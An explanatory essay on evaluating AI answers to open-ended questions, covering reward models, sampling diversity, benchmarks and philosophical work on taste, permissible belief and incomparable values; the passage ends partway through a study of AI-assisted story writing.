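# Questions Without a Single Right Answer: Judging AI Responses by Quality and Diversity Together

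## Open-ended questions and how AI answers are usually scored

An open-ended question has more than one acceptable answer, none of which is best for everyone or every purpose. People constantly ask AI systems open-ended questions, as when they request a poem, a three-day plan for Osaka, a laptop recommendation for learning Python, or a view on whether free speech contains a paradox. A closed question, such as how many atoms there are in 6.71 grams of sulfur, has one answer, which anyone can check with a periodic table.

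Developers of language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) mostly train and test them by giving each answer a score. The meaning of that score is plain for the sulfur question but much less so for the poem. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgments, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two chatbots wrote in February 2025 in reply to the same request. In one, written in neat rhymes, the fish dreams of the ocean. In the other, the fish has three seconds of memory and so finds every lap of the bowl new. Lambert asks which poem is better and compares this with the question of who the US president is. No fact determines which poem is better, but a developer who wants to train on them needs somebody to choose.

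Two bodies of research address this difficulty. One tries to measure whether a model's answers are varied as well as good. The other, pluralistic alignment, studies how a single system can serve people who want different things.

### How common such questions are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, counted open-ended questions in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT and its users. They kept only non-toxic English queries of 15 to 200 characters sent to GPT-4 models, which left 37,426. They then used GPT-4o to remove greetings and gibberish and to classify each remaining query by whether it had a single best answer or several equally valid ones. The 26,070 open-ended queries became the dataset Infinity-Chat and outnumbered the 8,817 closed-ended ones by about three to one.

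GPT-4o also sorted the open-ended queries by type. One query can belong to several types, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Type of request | Share of open-ended queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% | A joke about electric vehicles |
| Writing in a given genre | 38.5% | A play script in the style of Dilbert |
| Explaining a concept | 23.6% | The benefits of hardwood flooring |
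| Learning a skill | 23.5% | How to make a zombie game on Scratch |
| Analysis and interpretation | 22.6% | How inequality shapes international relations |
| Hypothetical scenarios | 22.2% | Society if telepathy became possible |
| Solving a problem | 19.3% | How to code an online forum |
| Brainstorming | 15.2% | A smartwatch feature for senior citizens |
| Recommendations | 11.0% | A secondhand laptop for learning Python |
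| Personal advice | 4.1% | Whether to help pay for a girlfriend's house |
| Controversial questions | 2.5% | Whether free speech contains a paradox |
| Value-laden questions | 2.3% | Arguments for allowing the death penalty |

Most of this traffic is writing, explaining and practical help. Politics and morals, which the phrase "no single right answer" may bring to mind first, make up a very small share. The labels are rough, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on only 74.7% of them.

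Jiang and colleagues checked the split between open and closed queries by showing 100 of the open-ended ones to 86 people, with three people judging each query. For 89 of them, a majority agreed that the query was open-ended. The same people estimated how many different, reasonable answers each query could have: 34.66% of the estimates were more than 20, 14.74% were 10 to 20, 31.87% were 3 to 10, and 18.73% were fewer than 3. These are probably percentages of individual judgments, not of queries, because they fit a total of 251 judgments exactly. The annotators often disagreed about the same query. One query, for example, received the estimates "fewer than 3", "more than 20" and "more than 20".

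Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) formed the opposite impression when they drew on WildChat to build *NOVELTYBENCH*, a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models. They wrote that the vast majority of WildChat prompts do not allow several valid answers. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different definitions and looked at different prompts. Jiang and colleagues looked only at short queries and defined "open-ended" broadly. Their examples include a request to paraphrase one sentence about a web domain, where the wording can vary a good deal but the content hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues wanted prompts to which a group of people would give many different answers. Neither definition draws a clear boundary. Infinity-Chat classified an email thanking Kathy for her reply and confirming her invoice as closed, though no two people would write it in the same words.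 The three-to-one ratio is best read as a count under a loose definition, for short English queries to one family of models.

### How a model produces an answer

The example question from here on is "Recommend a book for a long train journey." A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The output distribution is the set of all possible replies together with their probabilities. There are far too many possible replies for anyone to see the whole distribution, and a user who asks once gets a single draw from it.

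Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities at every step. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the probability of drawing that token is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that the book recommendation hangs on a single token, and that at a temperature of 1 the model names a thriller with probability 60%, a history with 30% and a book of poems with 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model names the thriller every time.

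*Effect of Temperature*, New York University's guide for its own users, describes high-temperature output as more random and "creative". The quotation marks are appropriate because temperature only reweights replies that the model could already have given. Raising it makes bad replies more likely along with good ones, and Jiang and colleagues note that high settings tend to produce incoherent text.

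Users have also been losing control over temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, as Opus 4.7 already did. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving that model at 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, ran every model at 1.0 and noted that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only that value. When the temperature is fixed, how much a model's answers to the same question vary depends on how much variety training has left in its output distribution.

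### How an answer gets its score

When answers to a request cannot be checked automatically, developers usually train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes in three steps. They first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human judgments of its answers and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

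A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to give any answer a single number for how good it is. The annotators seldom supply that number themselves. They usually see two answers to the same request and mark which they prefer and how strongly. Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that nobody could declare a tie, and then threw away the strength of the preference and kept only the winner. The reward model has to find numbers that would explain such choices. Most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

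P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every answer's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The human choices are relative too. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a pair may not be correct, since an annotator who sees two wrong answers will still pick the less wrong one.

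Once every answer has a score, a system can pick the highest. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers, scores them all and shows the user the top one without changing the language model. Lambert reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Reinforcement learning changes the model by raising the probability of answers that score well. The highest-scoring answer and the most probable answer can differ, because a model may name the thriller 60% of the time while the reward model scores the history higher. Training toward the score would then make the model more likely to name the history.

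Now suppose that 100 readers ask for a book for a long train journey. Forty want a thriller, 35 want history and 25 want poetry, and the system can recommend any of four books. The table shows how each group would rate each book, with higher numbers better. All these figures are fictitious.

| Readers | Thriller | History | Poetry | General bestseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who want a thriller | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
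| 35 who want history | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 25 who want poetry | 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

If a book's score is its average rating across all 100 readers, the bestseller gets 6.0, the thriller 4.8, the history 4.7 and the poetry 3.7. Picking the highest-scoring answer then means recommending the bestseller to everybody.

### One answer, a response set or the whole distribution

An evaluator could judge a single answer by asking how good a recommendation the bestseller is. The evaluator could also judge a response set, which is several answers to the same question taken as a group. The thriller, the history and the poetry together might serve these readers better than any one book alone. Finally, the evaluator could judge the output distribution, which is how often the model names each book.

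A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on another. A model that lists three well-chosen books when a user asks for three may name the bestseller 95 times out of 100 when a user asks for one. A model that names each of the three specialist books a third of the time has a varied output distribution, but a user who asks once still gets one book, quite possibly the wrong one.

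Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, show that a single answer can hide how repetitive a model's outputs are. When they repeatedly asked for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, most of the figures were called Elara and most of the biographies followed the same sentence template. A reader would have found nothing wrong with any one biography. The team also interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, most of them doctoral students, and found that they already distrusted single outputs. Many generated five or ten answers to get a feel for a prompt, and one had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, through the ChatGPT website. The group was small and unusually careful, but even they had no agreed way to describe how varied a set of texts was.

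Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two machine-learning conferences, COLM 2024 and ICLR 2025, and found that over 90% evaluated models on a single or best generation. They worry that this encourages developers to improve the one answer that counts and neglect the rest of the distribution. The worry is plausible given Lambert's account of the industry, in which the leading laboratories concentrate on raising their models' scores on a few key evaluations. The practice seems to have continued, since *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) still urged evaluators to replace one pass per example with 4, 8 or 16 samples.

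An evaluator can draw more samples from a model without judging them as a group. *Stochastic CHAOS* recommends more samples mainly for learning how accurate a model can be and how stable its scores are, and one could measure both with the sulfur question. On Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, a visitor can vote for one answer or declare a tie, but can't indicate that the pair offers a useful choice. NoveltyBench, built by Zhang and colleagues, does score answers as a group. It draws ten answers to each prompt, and an answer adds nothing to the total if it gives the user nothing beyond an earlier one.

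## Why a question can lack a single right answer

Ten replies to the question about sulfur atoms should all give the same answer, while ten book recommendations or ten poems about a goldfish should vary. Questions with several good answers also differ in kind, and a reply that suits one kind can be useless or misleading for another.

| Why there is no single right answer | Example | What a good reply does |
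|---|---|---|
| The question is underspecified | Which laptop should I buy? | Asks what the laptop is for |
| It turns on taste | Barolo or Barbaresco? | Offers variety, or fits the drinker |
| The evidence permits more than one rational conclusion | Did Richard III have the princes killed? | Says how uncertain the matter is, and why |
| The values at stake cannot be ranked against each other | Should I become a lawyer or a clarinettist? | Sets out the options and what each offers |
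| It asks for a random or invented item | Pick a number between 1 and 100 | Varies from one request to the next |

People also call a question open when it is merely unsolved or merely contested.

### Unknown answers and disputed answers

A question can have a right answer even if nobody knows it. In *No Right Answer?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) gives the example of whether King Richard III of England had his two young nephews killed in the Tower of London. Historians may never find out, but he either did or did not. Disagreement also doesn't show that a question lacks a right answer. If one person counts 25 chairs in a room and another counts 26, at least one of them has miscounted.

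Dworkin thought that lawyers and philosophers often make this mistake about the law. Suppose that a legislature declares "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The public is divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious, and few of the legislators had thought about it when they voted. Dworkin argued that even then, there may well be a right answer for the judge to find, so the judge may not have to simply choose.

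Dworkin's argument starts from concepts such as "valid contract" and "crime". Judges have a duty to enforce a contract if it is valid and a duty not to if it is not, and lawyers talk as if every contract must be one or the other. A critic might object that this overlooks a third category, much as the question "Is Tom young or old?" overlooks middle age. Dworkin agreed that a legal system could have such a category, an "inchoate" contract that judges may enforce or not as they think best. But lawyers treat "not valid" as the plain negation of "valid", and they use the concept precisely to rule out a middle position. A different critic might accept that there is no third category and still say that in borderline cases neither "valid" nor "not valid" is true, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man of a certain age is middle-aged. Dworkin answered several such arguments, including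 ones from vagueness and from controversy. If those answers failed, he could still make the weaker claim that any cases without a right answer are very rare in a mature legal system.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* points out that the logical part of this argument restricts what counts as negating a proposition of law and is only a preliminary step toward the full thesis. The argument also relies on courts having to reach a decision, which most open-ended questions don't require. A judge has to enforce Tom's contract or refuse to, but nobody has to declare one book the right one for a train journey. Dworkin himself accepted that the law sometimes leaves a choice open. When a statute sets a sentence of three to five years, the judge has no duty to impose either the maximum or the minimum. Even within law, then, asking whether a contract is valid may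 be asking for a fact, while asking how long a burglar should spend in prison may not be.

### Underspecified questions

"Is Mozart better than Michelangelo?" has no answer until somebody says in what respect. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls that respect a covering consideration and holds that every comparison of value needs one. The two men might compare one way at chess and another at spelling. Two people can also have different respects in mind without noticing, and then they seem to disagree when they do not. Mölder and Simm (2020) describe neighbors who argue over whether the music next door is loud. Mike means that he can hear it. June can hear it too, but she says it is not loud because it doesn't bother her.

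The natural remedy is to ask a clarifying question. In the earlier train journey example, asking each of the 100 readers "What do you like to read?" would show which book to recommend to them. When asking would be more trouble than it saves, a reply can state its assumption instead ("If you want something light, ...").

Asking for clarification does not always work. In *Faultless or Disagreement*, a paper about disputes over taste, Iacona notes that a speaker may have nothing definite in mind at first and settle on a meaning only as the conversation goes on. A reader who has never thought about what to read on trains cannot state a preference when asked. Offering that reader both a thriller and a book of poems may help more than asking a question, because choosing between them helps to form the preference.

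A question can also stay open after the person has specified it fully. A career can be good or bad in its salary, its interest, the company it brings and the time it leaves for a family. Chang allows that "goodness as a career" may be nothing more than this list. Someone who has filled in every item for two careers may still not know which is better, even though there is no more detail to add.

### Questions of taste

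Olivia thinks that Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks that Picasso is better. Both have seen plenty of each man's work and thought about it carefully. It seems natural to say that neither is mistaken. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines such cases as those in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault.

A short proof appears to show that this never happens. If Matisse is better, then Felicity believes something untrue, and if he is not, then Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake either way.

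One could accept the proof and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can ever tell which. Kölbel finds this unattractive because it ignores a distinction that everybody draws in practice. People who disagree about how many others are in the room count again because they assume somebody has made a mistake, but they don't assume this when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

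Another response is that the two women never contradicted each other, since Olivia meant only that she prefers Matisse and Felicity meant only that she does not. Kölbel objects that people distinguish between their preferences and their judgments. If Olivia spends Tuesday looking at paintings and on Wednesday no longer thinks that Matisse is better, she will say that her earlier belief about the painters was false. But she will still say that she was right about her own preference, because she did prefer Matisse at the time. If the two beliefs had the same content, she could not judge them differently.

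Kölbel's own solution is to change the rule about mistakes, so that a person makes a mistake if they believe something that is not true from their own perspective. Everyone's perspective has to agree on the number of chairs in a room, but perspectives can differ on whether sardines are tasty, so that claim may be true from one person's perspective and false from another's.

Iacona replies that there was nothing to solve, because no dispute is both faultless and a real disagreement. Suppose two wine connoisseurs open a €100 Barolo and a €100 Barbaresco. One says the Barolo is better, the other says the Barbaresco is, and they soon change the subject. Neither is at fault, but each has only expressed a preference. A friend then says that the Barolo is no better than a €0.99 wine from a discount shop. This time the connoisseurs argue, because they think anyone with enough experience of wine would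 come to agree with them. This is a real disagreement, and somebody is wrong. Iacona explains that people sometimes use "this is better" to express a personal liking and sometimes to make a judgment that is supposed to hold whatever the speaker likes.

Iacona's ambiguity seems to matter more for giving advice than the dispute over what truth is. Kölbel and Iacona can both accept that Barolo suits one drinker and Barbaresco another, so a recommendation should fit the drinker's palate if it is known and offer both wines if it isn't. The discount wine is a harder case, because adding it would make the list more varied but would not help a person who wanted to know which wine is well made. Taste also does not excuse plain errors, such as that of Kölbel's man who ranks one film star's looks above another's because he has forgotten what the other looked like. Similarly, readers may reasonably differ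 over the two goldfish poems, but a poem about a cat would fail the request whatever their taste.

### Evidence that permits more than one conclusion

The question about Richard III has a true answer, but the surviving evidence may allow more than one rational conclusion. Suppose two historians have read the same documents, and one concludes that Richard was guilty while the other concludes that he was innocent. According to the uniqueness thesis, at least one of them has reasoned badly, because a body of evidence makes only one attitude toward any claim rational. Permissivists reject this thesis and hold that both could be rational.

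The philosopher Roger White made an influential case for uniqueness in 2005. He imagines a juror who knows that the evidence in a trial makes it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally rational to believe the opposite. She could weigh the evidence, or she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either way she would end up with a belief that the evidence permits, and White sees no reason to expect careful weighing to bring her closer to the truth. Because it seems absurd that weighing evidence should be no better than taking a pill, he concludes that the evidence cannot have permitted both beliefs.

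Permissivists can answer that a juror already has standards for weighing evidence, such as how far to trust eyewitnesses, so she never chooses between the two beliefs from a neutral position. By her standards, the evidence supports only one verdict. She also thinks that her standards tend to lead to the truth, but she has no reason to think the same of the pill. A second juror may apply different but equally reasonable standards and reach the other verdict. This answer is good but incomplete, because a defender of uniqueness will deny that both sets of standards can be fully rational.

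An example from Kölbel shows where the two sides disagree. Rob and Mark have shared all their evidence about the World Cup, and Rob believes that Brazil will probably win while Mark denies it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Rob began with a probability of 60% and Mark with 30%, and both then learn something that should double the odds on Brazil (the probability that Brazil wins divided by the probability that it does not). Rob's odds rise from 1.5 to 3, or a probability of 75%. Mark's rise from about 0.43 to 0.86, or about 46%. Both men have updated correctly, but whether both conclusions are rational depends on whether 60% and 30% were both rational starting points, which the arithmetic cannot settle.

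A good reply to such a question states the uncertainty and explains what it depends on. Varying the answer would be a mistake, because an encyclopedia that told half its readers that Richard was guilty and the other half that he was innocent would misinform one half. Permissivism also doesn't excuse an adviser who says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. Many permissivists claim only that two people can rationally disagree given the same evidence, although some also think that one person could rationally change her mind without learning anything new.

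It is often hard to tell whether the evidence permits two conclusions or someone has misread it. When two doctors read the same scan and only one sees a tumor, the scan may be ambiguous or the other doctor may have missed something. Either way, the patient needs to know that the doctors disagree, and a further test would help more than a theory of rational belief.

### Values that cannot be ranked

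Now suppose that a person choosing between two careers has left nothing unspecified, knows her own tastes and is certain how each career would turn out. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that she may still face two options of which neither is better and which are not equally good either. Two answers that stand in this relation are incomparable. Raz's example was a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and Chang gave the reasoning the name "small-improvement argument". It has three premises and a conclusion:

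1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical career.
4. So the original legal career and the musical career were not equally good.

The argument works because anything better than one of two equal options must also be better than the other. If both careers scored 80 out of 100, a raise that lifted the legal career to 81 would make it the better choice. Someone who still does not find the legal career better after an extra $1,000 cannot have thought the two careers equal. Giving each career a single number therefore cannot capture her judgment. Andersson and Herlitz conclude more generally in *Value Incommensurability* that real numbers cannot accurately represent values if some options are incomparable.

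One objection is that one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and she just can't tell. Chang answers with an example where that kind of ignorance is hard to believe. You taste a cup of sharp, pungent coffee and a cup of soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. There seems to be no hidden fact about which drink tastes better to you.

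Chang concedes that a skeptic might accept this for drinks but not for careers, so she also gives a version that does not rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It starts with a legal career that pays so badly that it is worse than the musical one, and raises the salary a dollar at a time until the legal career is better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary along the way law must be neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equal at that salary, 50 cents more would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then turn the worse career into the better one, contradicting the premise, so the two careers cannot be equal at that salary.

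Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that all such reasoning assumes transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is better than C. Someone who is less sure of transitivity than of the principle that any option must be better than, worse than or equal to any other can run the argument backward and conclude that transitivity fails. He is right that the argument cannot persuade such a person. How much this matters depends on which principle one would rather give up, and losing transitivity would be a serious loss for anyone who wants to rank options.

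### Parity or vagueness?

Chang thinks two careers may be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal, because "better", "worse" and "equal" may not be the only ways in which two things can compare. She asks who was more creative, Mozart or Michelangelo, and supposes that neither was and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a row of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last in one respect, and ends with a very bad sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A slight change in one respect does not seem enough to make two comparable artists incomparable, so Chang works back up the row one step at a time and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. She calls the relation between them parity and says that they are "on a par".

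Chang therefore calls two items "incomparable" only when no positive relation holds between them, while Raz used the word whenever neither item is better and the two are not equal. In Raz's broader sense, careers that are on a par are still incomparable.

The row of sculptors resembles an old puzzle. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. The puzzle arises because "heap" has no sharp boundary. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable" in the same way.

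John Broome, in a chapter of the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, thinks that vagueness explains the whole phenomenon. In a range of colors from pure red to bluish purple, pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and bluish purple definitely is not. For some colors in between, it is neither true nor false that they are redder than the orange. Broome thinks that "better" behaves like "redder". His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French forces in Britain and staying in France with his mother. Leaving is better if the crossing is easy, and staying is better if it is very dangerous. For crossings in between, it is indeterminate which is better. Raz and Chang would say it is false that leaving is better in these cases, but on Broome's view it is neither true nor false.

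Broome once based much of his case on the collapsing principle, which holds that if it is false that X is redder than Y, but not false that Y is redder than X, then Y is redder. He now accepts that the principle sometimes fails, because of an example from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays and otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is not large, so it is definitely not a better destination than France. France is borderline large, so it is not false that France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He also points out that as the crossing becomes safer, leaving seems to become gradually better relative to staying. Vagueness explains this easily, and a zone where the two are simply incomparable does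 not, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the same view of value without using the collapsing principle.

Chang answers that people settle the two kinds of case differently, a point Chang calls "resolutional remainder". If a man is on the border of baldness, we can decide by fiat to call him bald, and nothing is left to resolve. If someone chooses law over music by tossing a coin, a real question about how to live seems to remain. This describes well how such choices feel, but it is harder to say whether the feeling is evidence of a fourth relation or only of the decision's importance.

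An adviser can leave that dispute open. Whether the careers are incomparable, on a par or a borderline case, no fact makes one definitely better, and a single confident recommendation would hide this. The adviser can instead present several options, explain the advantages and drawbacks of each, and leave the choice to the person who has to live with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the economist Amartya Sen held that a justified choice need only be maximal, meaning that no available option is better.

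Some options can still be worse than others of a different kind, so not every option belongs in the set. Talentlessi, an untalented sculptor, is worse than Mozart, a composer, and a miserable career in music can be worse than a splendid one in law. The same encyclopedia entry notes that pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values, does not by itself make options incomparable.

Repeated choices are especially difficult. Suppose a clarinettist turns down a legal career, then later gives up music for a slightly worse legal career, reasoning that neither is better. By the same reasoning, she then leaves law for a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each move looks defensible, yet she has ended up with a worse version of what she had. An adviser who says "either is fine" each time helps her do this, so advice on the later choices has to take account of what she has already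 given up.

### Random and invented items

A person who says "Pick a number between 1 and 100" does not care whether the answer is 37 or 52. Unlike the two careers, the two numbers are exactly equally good answers, which we can tell because 37 would become the better pick if it came with a free dollar.

The request is about how the number gets picked, so the standard applies to the distribution of answers, in which each number should come up 1% of the time. A program that always answers 37 gives an acceptable number every time but does not do what the user asked. This fault would be serious in a raffle. Any entrant can legitimately win, but if there are 20 entrants and the program names the first on the list 30% of the time, that person has six times a fair chance.

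For invented items, it is less clear how often each answer should appear. Reif and colleagues clearly got the name Elara too often, but the right frequencies might have matched the names people really had in the period, or been equal for every suitable name. A suitable name also has to be one that readers will believe for the character, such as a Norwegian sea captain born in 1850. Questions that call for invention, like questions of taste, need varied answers, but those answers must also be good enough to use.

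The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a related argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that some choices, such as how to spend a leisurely Sunday afternoon, are best left to whim and that ranking the options would be pointless. Chang objects that few choices are like this. Naming a minor character in a story is probably best left to whim, but naming a baby is not, even though a writer and a parent might ask for suggestions in almost the same words.

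### Questions that mix several reasons

In one Infinity-Chat query, a user asks whether to help pay for a girlfriend's house. Some facts are missing, such as how much money the user has. Nobody can be sure that the relationship will last. Generosity and financial security may both matter to the user, and there is no common scale for weighing them. Whether a contribution would give the user a share in the house is a legal question, which may well have a right answer. It makes sense to ask about the missing facts and establish the legal position first, because either could settle the matter before the user has to weigh any values.

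## The argument against aiming for the highest-scoring answer

A developer can accept that a question has no single right answer and still build a system that returns whichever answer scores highest. After all, the system has to return something. The argument that this is a mistake has four premises:

1. Some questions have several answers to which none is better, or which are best for different people.
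2. A single score has to rank those answers, call them tied, or average over the people who might use them.
3. A system that returns only the top-scoring answer discards the rest.
4. Users, or the public, lose something as a result.

If all four claims are true of a question, aiming for the highest-scoring answer is a mistake. The claim that somebody loses is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what people do with the answers they get.

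### Optimal and maximal answers

The first premise makes two claims, and either is enough for the argument. Philosophers dispute whether any answers are incomparable, but hardly anyone denies that a thriller suits one reader and a book of poems another, even if each reader could rank every book in the shop. Someone who rejects incomparability can therefore still accept the premise. People can usually say which of two replies is clearer or more accurate, which is a more practical objection. Such comparisons rule out many bad answers but seldom leave just one.

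If some answers are incomparable, it is no longer obvious what "the best answer" means. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguished two standards. For a menu of options S:

x is optimal if x is at least as good as every y in S

x is maximal if no y in S is better than x

When every pair of options can be ranked, the two standards pick out the same options, because an option that no other option beats must be at least as good as all the others. When some pairs can't be ranked, the standards can pick out different options. For example, a menu might contain a legal career, the same legal career at a slightly higher salary, and a musical career that is incomparable with both. The better-paid legal career and the musical career are maximal, but the original legal career is not, since the better-paid version is better. No career is optimal, because neither of the two maximal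 careers is at least as good as the other.

A finite menu always has a maximal option, provided that "better than" never forms a cycle. You can find a maximal option by starting anywhere and moving to a better option until nothing on the menu is better. Without cycles, the search never returns to an option it has left, so on a finite menu it must stop. On the career menu, a search that starts from the original legal career ends at the better-paid one, and a search that starts from music stays there.

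Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot decide which of two haystacks to eat. If the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and eating either is far better than starving. Sen also pointed out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging, which he called "decisional inescapability".

Defenders of scores have a good reply based on Sen's distinction. Suppose a system gives incomparable answers arbitrary scores but always scores a better answer above a worse one. Its top-scoring answer will then be maximal, so no user can complain that the system passed over something better. But the user still doesn't learn that other maximal answers exist, and a chatbot, unlike the donkey choosing between haystacks, can mention more than one.

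### Scores that depend on the person

The strongest objection to the second premise is that a score can depend on context. Poetry could score 9 for a reader who has just said that she loves Emily Dickinson and 1 for a reader who wants a thriller. If the system had information about what each of the 100 train travelers liked, it could recommend each traveler's single top-scoring book and average 9.0. Reward models already score an answer together with the user's request, so the score can reflect whatever the request reveals.

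This objection shows that the premise does not hold for scores in general, but it does hold when a score leaves out something relevant about the person, which the system often has no way to include. The request "Recommend a book for a long train journey" contains no information about taste, so any score for a reply has to average over the people who might have sent the request. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a framework for deciding when a model's answers should vary, Dhingra (2026) similarly argues that averaging over people with different preferences during training produces a model that fails to tell its users apart. Dhingra also notes that adding context is risky, because a model that follows a user's stated beliefs too closely ends up just agreeing with them.

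Context doesn't help at all when answers are incomparable for the same person. We saw from the small-improvement argument that one number per career cannot capture the would-be clarinettist's judgment, however much information about her goes into the score. A developer could instead give each career several numbers, such as one for salary and one for interest, and keep them separate. That would represent her situation better, but it would no longer be a single score, and often no career would rank first.

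### From one book to three

In the train example, the average ratings were 6.0 for the bestseller, 4.8 for the thriller, 4.7 for the history and 3.7 for the poetry. If the system can name only one book and cannot ask anything, it should name the bestseller. Every reader ranks it second, and it would win a vote against any of the other three. If the system instead recommended the thriller to a random 40% of readers, the history to 35% and the poetry to 25%, it would match the tastes of the group as a whole, but most readers would get a book meant for somebody else, and the average rating would fall to about 4.5.

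Now let the system name three books, and suppose that each reader takes the one they rate highest.

| Books offered | 40 thriller readers | 35 history readers | 25 poetry readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller, thriller, history | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.25 |
| Bestseller, thriller, poetry | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7.95 |
| Bestseller, history, poetry | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Thriller, history, poetry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

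The three top-scoring books give an average of 8.25. The best set gives 9.0, and it includes the poetry, which has the lowest score, and leaves out the bestseller, which has the highest. The best pair, the thriller and the history, averages 7.5 and also leaves out the bestseller. The bestseller scored well because every reader could tolerate it, but that matters much less when readers can choose a book they love. The poetry scored badly because 75 readers don't want it, but those readers can ignore it.

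All of this assumes that readers can tell which book suits them. If they picked at random from the thriller, the history and the poetry, the average would fall to 4.4, well below the bestseller's. The list beats the bestseller once about 35% of the readers in each group choose well, even if the rest pick at random. Readers could probably manage that with books, but people choosing among three medical treatments by name alone might not, so a list of treatments has to explain how they differ.

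A defender of the highest score can reply that a list is also an answer. If raters judge "a thriller, a history or some poems" by the book they would take from it, the list gets 9.0 and becomes the top-scoring answer. A system that aims at the top score would then return all three books and discard nothing these readers want. This is a good reply for recommendations and advice, but the system still has to find the right list, which it can't do by scoring books one at a time.

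Some requests can't be answered with a list. A parent who asks for a bedtime story wants one story, and a best man needs one toast. A model can also give everyone the same list, so that a hundred thousand travelers all hear about the same three books. Dhingra distinguishes variety within one response from variety across repeated responses, and reports that current models tend to provide the first at the expense of the second.

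### Whether anyone is worse off

The objection to the fourth premise succeeds for most answers that people read and then forget. Someone who enjoys a thriller loses nothing if a stranger is reading it too. The objection is weaker when people use an answer to make something for an audience, because a story or a slogan may be worth less if many others resemble it.

The best-known experiment on this is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, with the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those with the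 option used it. Another 600 people then rated the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing which writers had help.

Evaluators rated stories from the one-idea group 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness here meant roughly how publishable a story was and how well it suited its readers. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness. Writers who scored lower on a creativity test, which asked them to list ten unrelated words, gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

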